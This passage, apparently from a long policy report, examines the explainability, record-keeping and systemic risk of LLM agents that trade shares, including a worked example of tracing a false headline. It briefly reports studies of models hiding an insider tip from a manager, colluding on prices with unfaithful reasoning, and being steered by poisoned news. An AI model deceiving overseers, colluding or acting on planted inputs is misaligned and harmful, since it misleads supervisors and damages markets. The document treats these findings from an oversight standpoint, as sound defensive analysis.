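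If the fictional firm buys a US-listed share through a US broker-dealer, the broker-dealer's records begin when the order arrives, so they cannot show which headline the agent had read. A US firm that ran its own agent would have that information, but no US rule clearly requires it to be in the order record. FINRA notes that recordkeeping rules can apply when firms use generative AI. It suggests logging prompts and outputs but does not prescribe a format.

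### What would count as explainable

Article 2 of RTS 6 requires compliance staff to have a general understanding of how the firm's algorithms work. ESMA concludes from this that algorithms should be explainable and that the firm must be able to explain how AI affects the algorithms' decisions. The first conclusion is persuasive, because compliance staff can hardly understand a system that nobody can explain to them. The second is less persuasive if it means explaining every decision, since a person can understand a system in general without knowing why it made a particular trade. ESMA does not specify what kind of explanation is enough.

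The fictional firm cannot explain its vendor's model by examining the model's internal activity. Researchers have linked this kind of activity to concepts such as risk aversion, according to Ren and colleagues, but their methods generally require access to the model's weights.

A more realistic standard is that a compliance officer who did not build the agent can describe how the agent turns a headline into an order, which orders the controls block, and how often the agent departed from its intended behaviour in tests. For any order, the officer should also be able to find everything the model received and test which parts of it changed the decision. A firm can meet this standard with a hosted model if it keeps the right records.

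This explains only the effect of the inputs, not the model's reasoning, and a strict supervisor might object to that. However, requiring a full account of the reasoning would in practice rule out hosted LLMs. ESMA's briefing recommends that firms and supervisors recognise the use of AI in algorithmic trading, which suggests that ESMA does not intend to prohibit it.

### Why the agent's rationale is weak evidence

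The easiest explanation to collect is the rationale the agent writes for each order. However, in the financial classification test mentioned earlier, which Ren and colleagues review, models' explanations did not match what drove their answers.

The test, by AlMarri and colleagues (2025), used SHAP, a method that estimates how much each input contributes to an answer. It adds an input to every possible combination of the others and averages the change:

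$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\left[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\right]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ inputs, $S$ is a combination of inputs that excludes $i$, and $f(S)$ is the model's output when it receives only $S$.

Suppose the agent buys in 10 percent of runs when it sees neither a positive note nor a price fall, in 60 percent with only the note, in 20 percent with only the price fall, and in 90 percent with both. The note adds 50 percentage points alone and 70 when the price has also fallen, so its average contribution is 60 points. The price fall adds 10 points alone and 30 with the note, an average of 20. A rationale that gives the price fall as the main reason is therefore misleading.

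The method needs many more model calls as the number of inputs grows. Ten inputs have 1,024 combinations, and running each one 20 times would take 20,480 calls. Removing inputs can also create situations the agent would never meet in practice. For most reviews, the firm would do better to remove only the one or two inputs it suspects.

Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. These reasoning traces are longer than a rationale but have similar weaknesses. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026), which Ren and colleagues review, studied LLMs that set prices for competing firms. The most collusive model openly stated its intent to cooperate, but its reasoning was unfaithful. The model with the most faithful reasoning still kept prices above the competitive level. A monitor that only reads the reasoning could therefore miss harmful behaviour even when that reasoning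 is faithful.

There is still good reason to read the traces. In the merger-tip experiment, GPT-4 hid the tip from its manager but discussed it in private reasoning that the researchers could read. Korbak and colleagues (2025) argue that a model often has to work through a hard task in writing, which gives a monitor a chance to notice bad intentions. They also warn that changes in training could make the traces less informative.

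Deciding whether to buy on one headline may be so easy that the agent doesn't need to write out much reasoning. The fictional firm should therefore treat its agent's traces as a source of leads. A mention of an unpublished bid is reason enough to stop the agent and investigate, but a trace that mentions only the published news is poor evidence that the agent used nothing else.

### Ten signals and a reconstruction test

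If the agent's own account is unreliable, the firm needs other records. In their November 2026 survey, Ren and colleagues list ten signals that help a reviewer understand an agent's behaviour. The table lists them from most to least often recorded in studies.

| Signal | What a reviewer can learn | Among the five required elements? |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and confidence | Why the agent claims it acted, and how sure it claims to be | Yes |
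| Time-stamped inputs | What information the agent had, and where it came from | Yes |
| Model version and configuration | What exactly was running | Yes |
| Messages between agents | Which agent passed on a belief or task | No |
| Evaluation over time | Whether past confidence and performance held up | No |
| State and memory | When a belief entered memory, and which decisions read it | No |
| Order linked to intent | The purpose and authorisation behind an order | Yes |
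| Human intervention | Who approved or overrode an order, and why | Yes |
| External records | What a venue, broker or other outsider recorded | No |
| Identical-input replay | Whether the decision repeats | No |

The last column refers to the survey's reconstruction test, which a study passes if a reviewer can reconstruct a single decision from the records alone. No study that Ren and colleagues reviewed records all five elements, and the most that any of them records is three. Alpha Arena, a contest in which models traded crypto with real money, kept the inputs, the reasoning and the link between order and intent. The authorisation system by Gong and colleagues also kept that link, along with human approvals and the policy version, but not the reasoning behind the order.

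These results are provisional. One person coded the studies, often from summaries instead of full papers, and most of the studies did not aim to keep records for an auditor. Trading firms may also keep better records than researchers publish. The survey is therefore stronger evidence of a gap in the research than of poor practice at firms.

The five elements also omit memory, although when Ren and colleagues introduce the test, they include the context the agent retrieved, which would cover its notes. A study could therefore record all five elements and still miss a false note that led to the order. The fictional firm should also record its agent's notes.

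### A record of one order

Suppose that at 09:12 the news feed delivers item 498, a false story that the company has won a large contract. The agent buys 5,000 shares and writes note 17, "Outlook positive: large contract". At 11:02, a genuine and harmless story arrives about the date of the company's annual results, and the agent buys another 5,000 shares. The record of this second order might look like this.

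| Field | Entry | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Number 2: buy 5,000 shares at no more than €20.00, submitted at 11:02:41 | Firm's record, which the venue's copy can confirm |
| Algorithm code | AGENT-03 for both decision and execution | Firm's record |
| New inputs | Item 512, "Company confirms date of annual results", received at 11:02:09; latest price €19.96 | Firm's record, which the news agency and venue can confirm |
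| Notes in the context | Note 17, written at 09:12:40 while item 498 was in the context | Firm's record |
| Configuration | Model version requested and returned, prompt version 12, sampling settings, approved tool list | Firm's record and the vendor's reply |
| Tool calls | Order book requested at 11:02:25, with the full result; order requested at 11:02:38 | Firm's record |
| Rationale | "Results are on schedule and the outlook is positive. The price is within the limit." | Agent's own account |
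| Checks and authorisation | 5,000 shares already bought, none in open orders; new total 10,000 of 40,000; all controls passed | Firm's record |
| Human involvement | No approval of this order; the head of risk approved the configuration before launch | Firm's record |
| Fills | 3,200 shares at €19.98 and 1,800 at €20.00, for €99,936 in total | Venue's record |
| Replay, added during a review | Bought in 18 of 20 runs with note 17, and in 2 of 20 without it | New test on the recorded inputs |

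The rules on order records cover the order, the code and the fills. A reviewer with only those fields would find a normal purchase within every limit. The rationale would not help much either, because it does not mention the contract.

The rationale should be the only part of the record that relies on the model's own account. The firm's ordinary code should write the rest, including the list of notes the model used, without asking the model. If the model reported which notes it had used, that list would rely on the model's account just as the rationale does.

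### Tracing the false headline

At 11:40, the news agency withdraws item 498. The firm's monitoring links the item to the first order because it was in the agent's context when the agent placed that order. The second order is harder to find because the agent was reading item 512 by then.

The reviewer first disables the order tool, then searches forward from item 498. The record of note 17 shows that the agent wrote it while the false story was in its context. The reviewer searches for every later context that contained note 17 and finds the second order. Any note that the agent wrote with note 17 in its context is also suspect, so the reviewer repeats the search until no more notes or orders turn up. The firm now knows that the false story may have affected orders for 10,000 shares, which cost about €200,000.

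A reviewer can also trace backwards from the second order, first confirming that item 512 is genuine, then following note 17 to item 498.

The daily memory reset does not prevent this problem, because both purchases happened before the first reset. But it does keep the search short, because if the agent had kept its notes for a year, almost every later decision might have had some connection to the false story.

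Such a search finds everything the story could have affected, including things it did not affect. In AutoRedTrader, another experiment that Ren and colleagues review, 69 percent of fake news items reached the agent's decision but only 26.7 percent changed the trade. The replay in the last row of the record helps distinguish actual effects from possible ones. Removing the note cut the purchase rate from 90 to 10 percent, so the note very probably mattered. The replay cannot prove that the original purchase depended on the note, because the agent sometimes buys without it.

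The firm should not wait for a loss before starting such a review. In *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, also covered by the survey, the median loss from a successful attack was zero. If the company's share price rises after the false story, the fictional firm makes money on a bad decision and may never review it.

Mistakes are harder to trace when a system uses several models. Ren and colleagues cite a benchmark called Who&When, on which the best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5 percent of failed runs but the decisive step in only 14.2 percent. The tasks were not about trading, but the result is a good reason to record every message between agents instead of trying to reconstruct the messages afterwards.

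Ren and colleagues propose that firms with too many decisions to review by hand use an LLM to draft findings for a human auditor. This LLM would have read-only access to the records, come from a different model family than the trading agent, and have to cite a record for every finding. They have not tested the proposal. The fictional firm would not need this LLM because its agent places so few orders.

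### Retention, privacy and vendor logs

The five-year rule clearly covers the order data, but it is less certain whether it also covers the prompt, notes and reasoning. US rules require broker-dealers to keep internal communications about their business for at least three years, but it is debatable whether a note that an agent writes to itself is a communication.

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically and requires the logs to be kept for at least six months. These requirements probably do not apply to the agent, and six months would be too short anyway, because a supervisor may ask about an order years later.

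The simplest policy is for the firm to keep the whole decision record for as long as it keeps the order data. Storage would cost little, because a context of 60,000 tokens takes up about 240 kilobytes, and 1,000 decisions a year for five years would need about 1.2 gigabytes. The firm should include decisions not to trade, which leave no order record. For example, if the agent buys on every false story and ignores every correction, the order data will show the purchases but not the ignored corrections.

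The records also have to be safe from tampering. Ren and colleagues count a record as self-report if the agent can rewrite it, however detailed the record is. The firm should store the records where neither the agent nor its developers can edit them. It can also add to each record a digital fingerprint of the previous one, so that if an old record is altered, it no longer matches the fingerprint in the next.

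Keeping everything can conflict with privacy law. An agent's context may contain names from news stories, or staff e-mails that a search tool found. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires a legal basis for storing personal data and forbids keeping it longer than its purpose requires. The duty to keep order data is a strong basis for keeping the order record but a weaker one for keeping unrelated e-mails for five years. Deleting the names later could change the result of a replay. Keeping such material away from the agent is better, and also reduces the risk of insider dealing.

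If an unpublished takeover plan reaches the agent, the agent's log will contain inside information. The firm then has to restrict access to the log while preserving it as evidence.

The fictional firm should not count on the vendor to keep a copy. If the vendor deletes requests after 30 days, reviewers who start two months after the trade will find no copy of the request there. The firm may even want the vendor to delete the data immediately for privacy reasons, which would leave the firm's own log as the only record.

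Some evidence never reaches the firm. A vendor may return only a summary of the model's reasoning, or change a safety filter without mentioning it in the reply. The firm can ask for this information, citing the access that ESMA expects outsourcing contracts to provide. If the vendor refuses, the decision record should note what is missing.

The vendor may also retire the model long before the five years end, and then nobody can replay the decision under the original configuration. The firm should therefore replay a sample of orders every month and replay any suspicious order as soon as it finds it.

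## Risks across firms and proposed rule changes

RTS 6 requires a firm to test, limit and keep records of its own agent. The firm does not have to find out how other firms' agents would react to the same news, and usually it cannot. So twenty agents that each behave acceptably can still push a share price down together.

### Twenty agents and one false story

Suppose twenty firms run agents that hold shares in the fictional company, and each agent may sell up to 5,000 shares per order. A false story reports that the company has lost its largest customer. In tests before launch, each agent sold in response to 5 percent of false stories like this one, and each firm accepted that rate.

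The effect on the market depends on how often the agents make this mistake together, which none of the firms has measured and which can't be determined from the twenty test reports. If the agents' mistakes are independent, one agent sells on average, and the chance that ten or more sell is about one in 90 million. If the agents always react alike, all twenty sell 5% of the time.

Real agents would probably fall in between. The formula that adjusted the number of test runs for correlation also applies to agents that read the same story. With a correlation of 0.3 between their decisions, twenty agents are as diverse as about three independent ones. Adding more firms hardly helps, because the equivalent number of independent agents can never exceed 1 divided by the correlation, or about 3.3.

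The damage also depends on market depth, the quantity that other traders are willing to buy near the current price. Suppose the order book has orders to buy 10,000 shares at €20.00 and another 10,000 at each ten-cent step below that, and no new buyers arrive.

| Agents that sell | Shares sold | Last price | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | €20.00 | 0% |
| 5 | 25,000 | €19.80 | 1% |
| 20 | 100,000 | €19.10 | 4.5% |
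| 20, and again after the fall | 200,000 | €18.10 | 9.5% |

Each of these orders could pass controls like the fictional firm's. None exceeds 5,000 shares or €100,000, and each is within 3 percent of the latest price, because the permitted range moves down with the price. In a real market, some investors would buy at the lower prices, although others might cancel their bids. In 2022, mistaken sales by Citigroup alone coincided with a fall of about 4 percent in a European share index.

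The fictional firm's agent can only buy, so it could not join this sale. But it could add to the opposite problem, where a false story about a contract makes twenty agents buy at once and overpay.

### What the agents share

The most obvious factor firms have in common is the model. In a survey for Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 76 percent of industry respondents used OpenAI's models, 57 percent Google's and 35 percent Anthropic's, with many firms using several vendors. These figures cover every use of AI, including summarising documents, so the concentration among trading agents could be higher or lower.

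Firms may also write similar prompts. If twenty firms tell their agents to react quickly to important news and limit losses, the agents have much the same strategy. The software around the model can also make agents act alike. In the second crypto fleet, a display setting that left the fourth-ranked gainer off a list changed what agents with different owners bought.

Agents from different vendors may still make the same decisions, because they may read the same news. Wang and Saxena's three models came from different vendors, but all three usually sold after reading the same report of accounting irregularities. Selling may have been a sensible decision for each model individually, but a market also needs buyers.

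An outage at a vendor affects all its customers at once. If the fictional firm's model stops replying, the safe response is not to trade. But if many firms do this together, a falling market could lose the buyers it needs. Suppose half the offers to buy in the example come from agents whose vendor fails, while the twenty sellers use other vendors. Offers for only 5,000 shares then remain at each price, so the first 100,000 shares sold push the price down to €18.10 instead of €19.10. Jakubowski reports a warning from Hall, of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, that trading agents could threaten the supply of such offers.

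Vendor updates can also synchronise firms that have pinned an old version. When the vendor retires that version, these firms all have to move by the same date, often to the same replacement.

Many firms have a limited understanding of these dependencies. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news article that draws on the Financial Times, gives results from a British survey in which third parties supplied 53 percent of the AI systems that firms considered most important. Only 24 percent of firms claimed a deep understanding of these systems, and 81 percent relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances. Three suppliers accounted for 79 percent of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported. In the previous survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), the top three suppliers accounted for 73 percent of reported cloud providers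 and 44 percent of reported model providers. The model market was thus less concentrated than the cloud market, and an outage at one cloud company could stop several vendors' models at once.

### Herding in simulated markets

Researchers have found evidence both for and against the idea that LLM agents move together.

In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Lopez-Lira (2025) simulated a share market with an order book, partial fills and dividends, where LLM agents with different strategies, information and starting wealth competed. The agents followed their assigned strategies consistently, and Lopez-Lira concludes that prompts can produce correlated behaviour that affects market stability. This conclusion follows fairly naturally, because agents that reliably follow similar prompts will tend to trade alike. But the simulation does not measure how similar the prompts of competing firms are,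 and firms have a commercial reason to make them different.

A Federal Reserve working paper, *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), reports contrary evidence. Hansen and Lee repeated classic laboratory experiments on herding with LLMs in place of people. Each participant receives a private clue about an asset's value, sees how earlier participants traded, and then decides whether to buy or sell. A participant herds by ignoring the clue and copying the others. The LLMs mostly relied on their own clues and herded less than people had. But when Hansen and Lee explicitly guided them to maximise profit, the LLMs could be induced to herd in situations where copying others was the best choice.

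These findings are compatible because agents can trade alike without copying each other. In the laboratory, participants receive different clues, so an agent that trusts its own clue adds an independent opinion. But if twenty agents at different firms receive the same headline, they can all sell at the same moment even if each ignores what the others do. The Federal Reserve experiments are therefore reassuring about panics that spread from trader to trader, but much less so about a false story that reaches everyone at once.

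Neither study shows how live markets would behave. The agents had no real money at stake and no risk department watching them, and the models are now old. A real market also contains pension funds, market makers and conventional algorithms that may trade against the agents. Simulated crashes can depend heavily on a few recorded answers, as they did in Wang and Saxena's market.

Few regulated firms let agents trade, so there is little live evidence to replace the simulations. The Bank of England and the FCA published the British survey, their fourth on the subject, in October as *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that 80 percent of firms that completed the full survey used agents to support decisions that people controlled, some 46 percent had agents that could act within set restrictions, and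 2 percent had agents with broad autonomy. 凤凰网 reports that fewer than a tenth expected agents to execute trades within a year. About 100 firms completed the full survey and described their own use, so it could easily have missed a handful of early adopters.

St. Clair (2026) reports in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* that traders consider agentic trading a distant prospect, partly because of the risk of rogue agents. Traders know the business well, but they are also the people an agent would replace.

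### The Bank of England's work in 2026

The Bank of England has examined trading agents more openly than most authorities. Its Financial Policy Committee (FPC) looks for risks to the whole financial system, so it is well placed to study agents that are safe individually but could still create risk together. In March 2026, the FPC found that firms had not yet adopted generative or agentic AI in a way that would endanger the system. It expected the risks to increase, "potentially rapidly", and asked the Bank and the FCA for further work on agents in payments and financial markets (Bank of England, *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026*, 2026).

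Parliament's Treasury Committee wanted faster action and accused the Bank of a "wait and see" approach. Sarah Breeden, the deputy governor for financial stability, rejected that description in a letter of 1 April. *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026) describes plans to simulate the conditions under which trading agents might herd and worsen a crisis. The committee had also asked for AI-specific stress tests. Breeden agreed that stress tests were valuable but offered scenario analysis that would feed into the Bank's broader tests.

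The simulations became Project Logos, which the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation of central banks, launched on 4 June with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. In *Project Logos* (2026), LLM agents act as portfolio managers in a simulated market. The researchers plan to compare them with agents that follow simple fixed rules, identify what makes their trades correlated, and see whether they amplify stress. They will also test ways to change the agents' behaviour. The comparison is especially useful because a crash in a simulation full of LLMs might also have happened without them.

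Breeden (2026) set out the reasoning in *Agents of change*, delivered on 30 June at the European Central Bank's forum in Sintra. Breeden said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. Agents that respond alike to the same triggers could amplify volatility in a crisis, especially if their objectives drift from those they were given. Supervisors then have to ask whether the financial system can observe and contain the agents' combined behaviour, as well as whether each firm uses its models properly.

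In the speech, Breeden also raised doubts about existing law. "Our frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents," she said, adding that human approval of every action was unlikely to be realistic. Seers (2026), reporting for Reuters, described this as a potential shift after years in which the Bank had insisted that existing frameworks were sufficient. The change was real but small. The April letter had already included a promise to keep those frameworks under review, and Breeden proposed no new rules, saying only that more sophisticated ones on governance and accountability "may be needed".

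In October, the Bank was considering a stress test of AI's effect on the financial sector, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026). Business Quarter reports that in November the FPC still considered agents to have limited use in systemically important functions, but called for safeguards to grow with the agents' authority. The committee also recognised that agents could cause problems together even when each works as its firm intended. BIS does not appear to have published results from Logos, so these warnings still rest on reasoning and earlier research.

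### Six possible reforms

Supervisors and researchers have suggested several ways to deal with risks that no single firm can see.

| Reform | What it would address | Main cost | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing agents in a shared simulator | Agents that amplify one another's trades | Firms expose their strategies, and every major update calls for a new test | Whether real traders behave like simulated ones |
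| Reporting each agent's model | Hidden dependence on one model | A small amount of extra reporting | Whether agents on that model actually trade alike |
| Notice of vendor updates | Surprise changes at many firms | Slower release of improvements and security fixes | Firms that all switch on the same day |
| Oversight of critical third parties | Outages and weak security at major suppliers | Supervisors' time and suppliers' compliance work | Bad decisions by a model that is running normally |
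| A market-wide halt for faulty AI | A price spiral already under way | Lost trading, including sales that reduce risk | The cause, and further selling afterwards |
| Supervision by software agents | Patterns across firms as they develop | Sharing and protecting sensitive data | False alarms, and weaknesses common to traders and supervisors |

A shared simulator would let a supervisor run the twenty agents in one market and see what happens when a false story arrives. The computing is affordable, since a thousand simulated sessions with fifty decisions per agent would take a million decisions and cost about $168,000. This assumes 60,000 tokens per decision at the price Jia paid for a small model. Persuading competitors to hand over working agents would be harder. A firm could also submit a more cautious agent than the one it trades with.

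The supervisor could learn much of this without a simulated market. It could send all twenty firms the same 200 new stories, some of them false, and ask each firm to run its agent on every story 30 times and return only the decisions. This would cost each firm about $1,000 in model fees and reveal nothing about its prompt. The supervisor could then calculate the correlation, which no firm can measure alone. The test would not capture feedback between the agents' trades and the price. The Bank has run structured stress simulations in which firms say what they would do, then respond again after learning what others did. A similar exercise could supply some of the missing feedback.

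Having firms report which model each agent uses would be easier still. Firms already assign a code to each algorithm for their transaction reports, and a supervisor could require them to register the vendor and model version behind that code. If fourteen of the twenty agents used one model, the supervisor would know which vendor to contact during an outage. But the register would not cover retail customers who connect their own agents, and it would be a poor measure of correlation, because two agents on the same model may have opposite instructions and agents on different models may sell in response to the same headline.

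techUK, a trade association for technology companies, has itself urged vendors to be more transparent about changes to their models and their retirement. Notice would help each firm retest in time. To keep firms from all switching together, the vendor could offer the old and new versions side by side for several months. Security fixes need an exception, because attackers may exploit a published flaw within days. Haste has its own dangers, though. The FPC warned in Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 26 June 2026* (2026) that patching software faster and more often could itself become a source of systemic risk, by causing errors and outages in connected services.

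Oversight of critical third parties would reach suppliers directly. The UK finalised its rules in November 2024, but they apply only to companies that the Treasury designates, and by April 2026 it had designated none, according to Breeden. The Treasury Committee wanted the major AI and cloud providers designated by the end of the year, and techUK also called for the first designations without further delay. In the EU, the Digital Operational Resilience Act provides for similar oversight of critical technology suppliers. In November, the European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) still listed heavy reliance on a few providers as a risk.

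Designation makes most sense for cloud companies, because their failure would interrupt much more than trading. The UK regime deals with failures and disruptions in a supplier's service, and the supplier has had no outage if its model replies promptly but twenty agents using it misread a false story.

In her speech, Breeden raised the possibility of guardrails that would limit or stop trading across the whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. These would go beyond the kill functionality that firms use to stop their own algorithms. Exchanges already halt trading in response to price moves, whatever the cause. US exchanges normally pause all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 percent from the previous day's close, and EU venues must be able to halt trading after a large, rapid price movement.

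In the example with twenty agents, suppose the venue halts trading before any sale more than 5 percent below €20.00. The first round of selling goes through and ends at €19.10. In the second round, two agents sell at €19.00, and the halt stops the other eighteen. The halt gives people time to discover that the story is false, and it works even if nobody knows that LLMs were responsible.

A trading halt that applied only to AI agents would require a way to identify their orders, which current order messages do not provide. It could also do harm by removing agents that are buying. An ordinary halt therefore seems better in most crashes. An AI-only halt would be useful mainly if a vendor announced a dangerous fault before prices had moved much, and even then supervisors could instead ask the affected firms to switch off their agents.

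*The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, 2025) proposes monitoring software at four levels: beside each model, across each firm, at the regulator, and with independent auditors. The regulator's software would look for collusion or instability across the sector, and the system could quarantine a harmful agent in real time. The paper's example, in which spoofing emerges among trading agents, shows how the design is meant to work but not whether a supervisor could operate it.

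The regulator's layer is the valuable part, since only an authority with many firms' data can see twenty agents at once. It need not use LLMs. In ReguSim, a simple statistical method recognised manipulation better than the language models did, and if a supervisor's software ran on the same vendor's model as the traders' agents, one outage could disable both. Breeden suggested that central banks might use agentic technology to generate crisis scenarios, possibly with a "digital twin" of the financial system. Generating scenarios is a safer place to start than giving a system the power to quarantine, because a bad scenario wastes an analyst's time, while a false alarm could stop a legitimate trader.

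Another idea in Breeden's letter and speech is to build public policy objectives into the agents' goals. An agent might, for example, be told not to sell heavily into a falling market. A firm would find it hard to reconcile this with its duty to a client who wants to sell, and prompts do not reliably limit what an agent does. If every agent received the same instruction, they might also all wait and then sell together.

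### The case for technology-neutral rules

The Bank's April letter contains perhaps the best official defence of leaving the rules unchanged. Breeden described existing regulation as flexible and focused on outcomes, and noted that many respondents to a 2022 consultation saw no regulatory barriers to safe and responsible use of AI. Firms at the Bank's later round tables also supported the framework. In the US, FINRA likewise applies its existing rules to generative AI, and techUK wants financial firms to build on their existing frameworks for operational resilience and outside suppliers.

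Firms' support for the rules is weaker evidence than it appears. Firms can find the rules easy to comply with because they work well or because they require too little. The absence of barriers to adoption also does not show whether crowded selling is a risk.

A better argument against technology-specific rules is that they go out of date, as the source-code repository in the CFTC's abandoned Regulation AT would have done once firms used hosted models. A rule against disorderly trading, by contrast, covers both conventional algorithms and LLM agents. Technology-specific rules also invite disputes about definitions, and a firm might keep an inferior conventional algorithm just to avoid the extra duties.

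Crowded trades can also occur without AI. After war broke out in the Middle East this year, hedge funds cut their net borrowing against British government bonds by 21 percent, or £19 billion, according to Bank of England records. A small number of funds had been pursuing similar strategies, and their selling amplified the moves in bond yields. The market absorbed the selling, partly because reforms after an earlier crisis had made certain investment funds hold more cash and other liquid assets. Those reforms work whatever causes the selling. A defender of neutral rules could reasonably argue that deeper markets and less borrowing would do more good than a register of language models.

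This argument is persuasive about halts, borrowing and the duties of individual firms. It does not solve the problem of the twenty test reports, because better compliance by each firm would still not show how closely different firms' agents' mistakes coincide. Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, seemed to recognise the limits of looking at firms separately when he called for greater awareness of system-wide risk in *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI* (2026).

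A supervisor could collect the missing information with a technology-neutral rule that requires firms to report any outside product that helps decide their trades, whether it is an LLM, a conventional price forecast or a risk model. The rule would cover more than LLMs because firms that buy the same forecast can crowd into the same trade as easily as firms that use the same LLM.

Such a report and a common set of test stories would cost little, and supervisors could drop both if they proved useless. Supervisors could also use them to judge whether anything stronger is necessary. If the twenty agents' decisions had a correlation of 0.05, the agents would be about as diverse as ten independent ones, and supervisors could reasonably require nothing more. At 0.5, they would be about as diverse as two, and there would be a strong case for running them together in a simulator before they trade.
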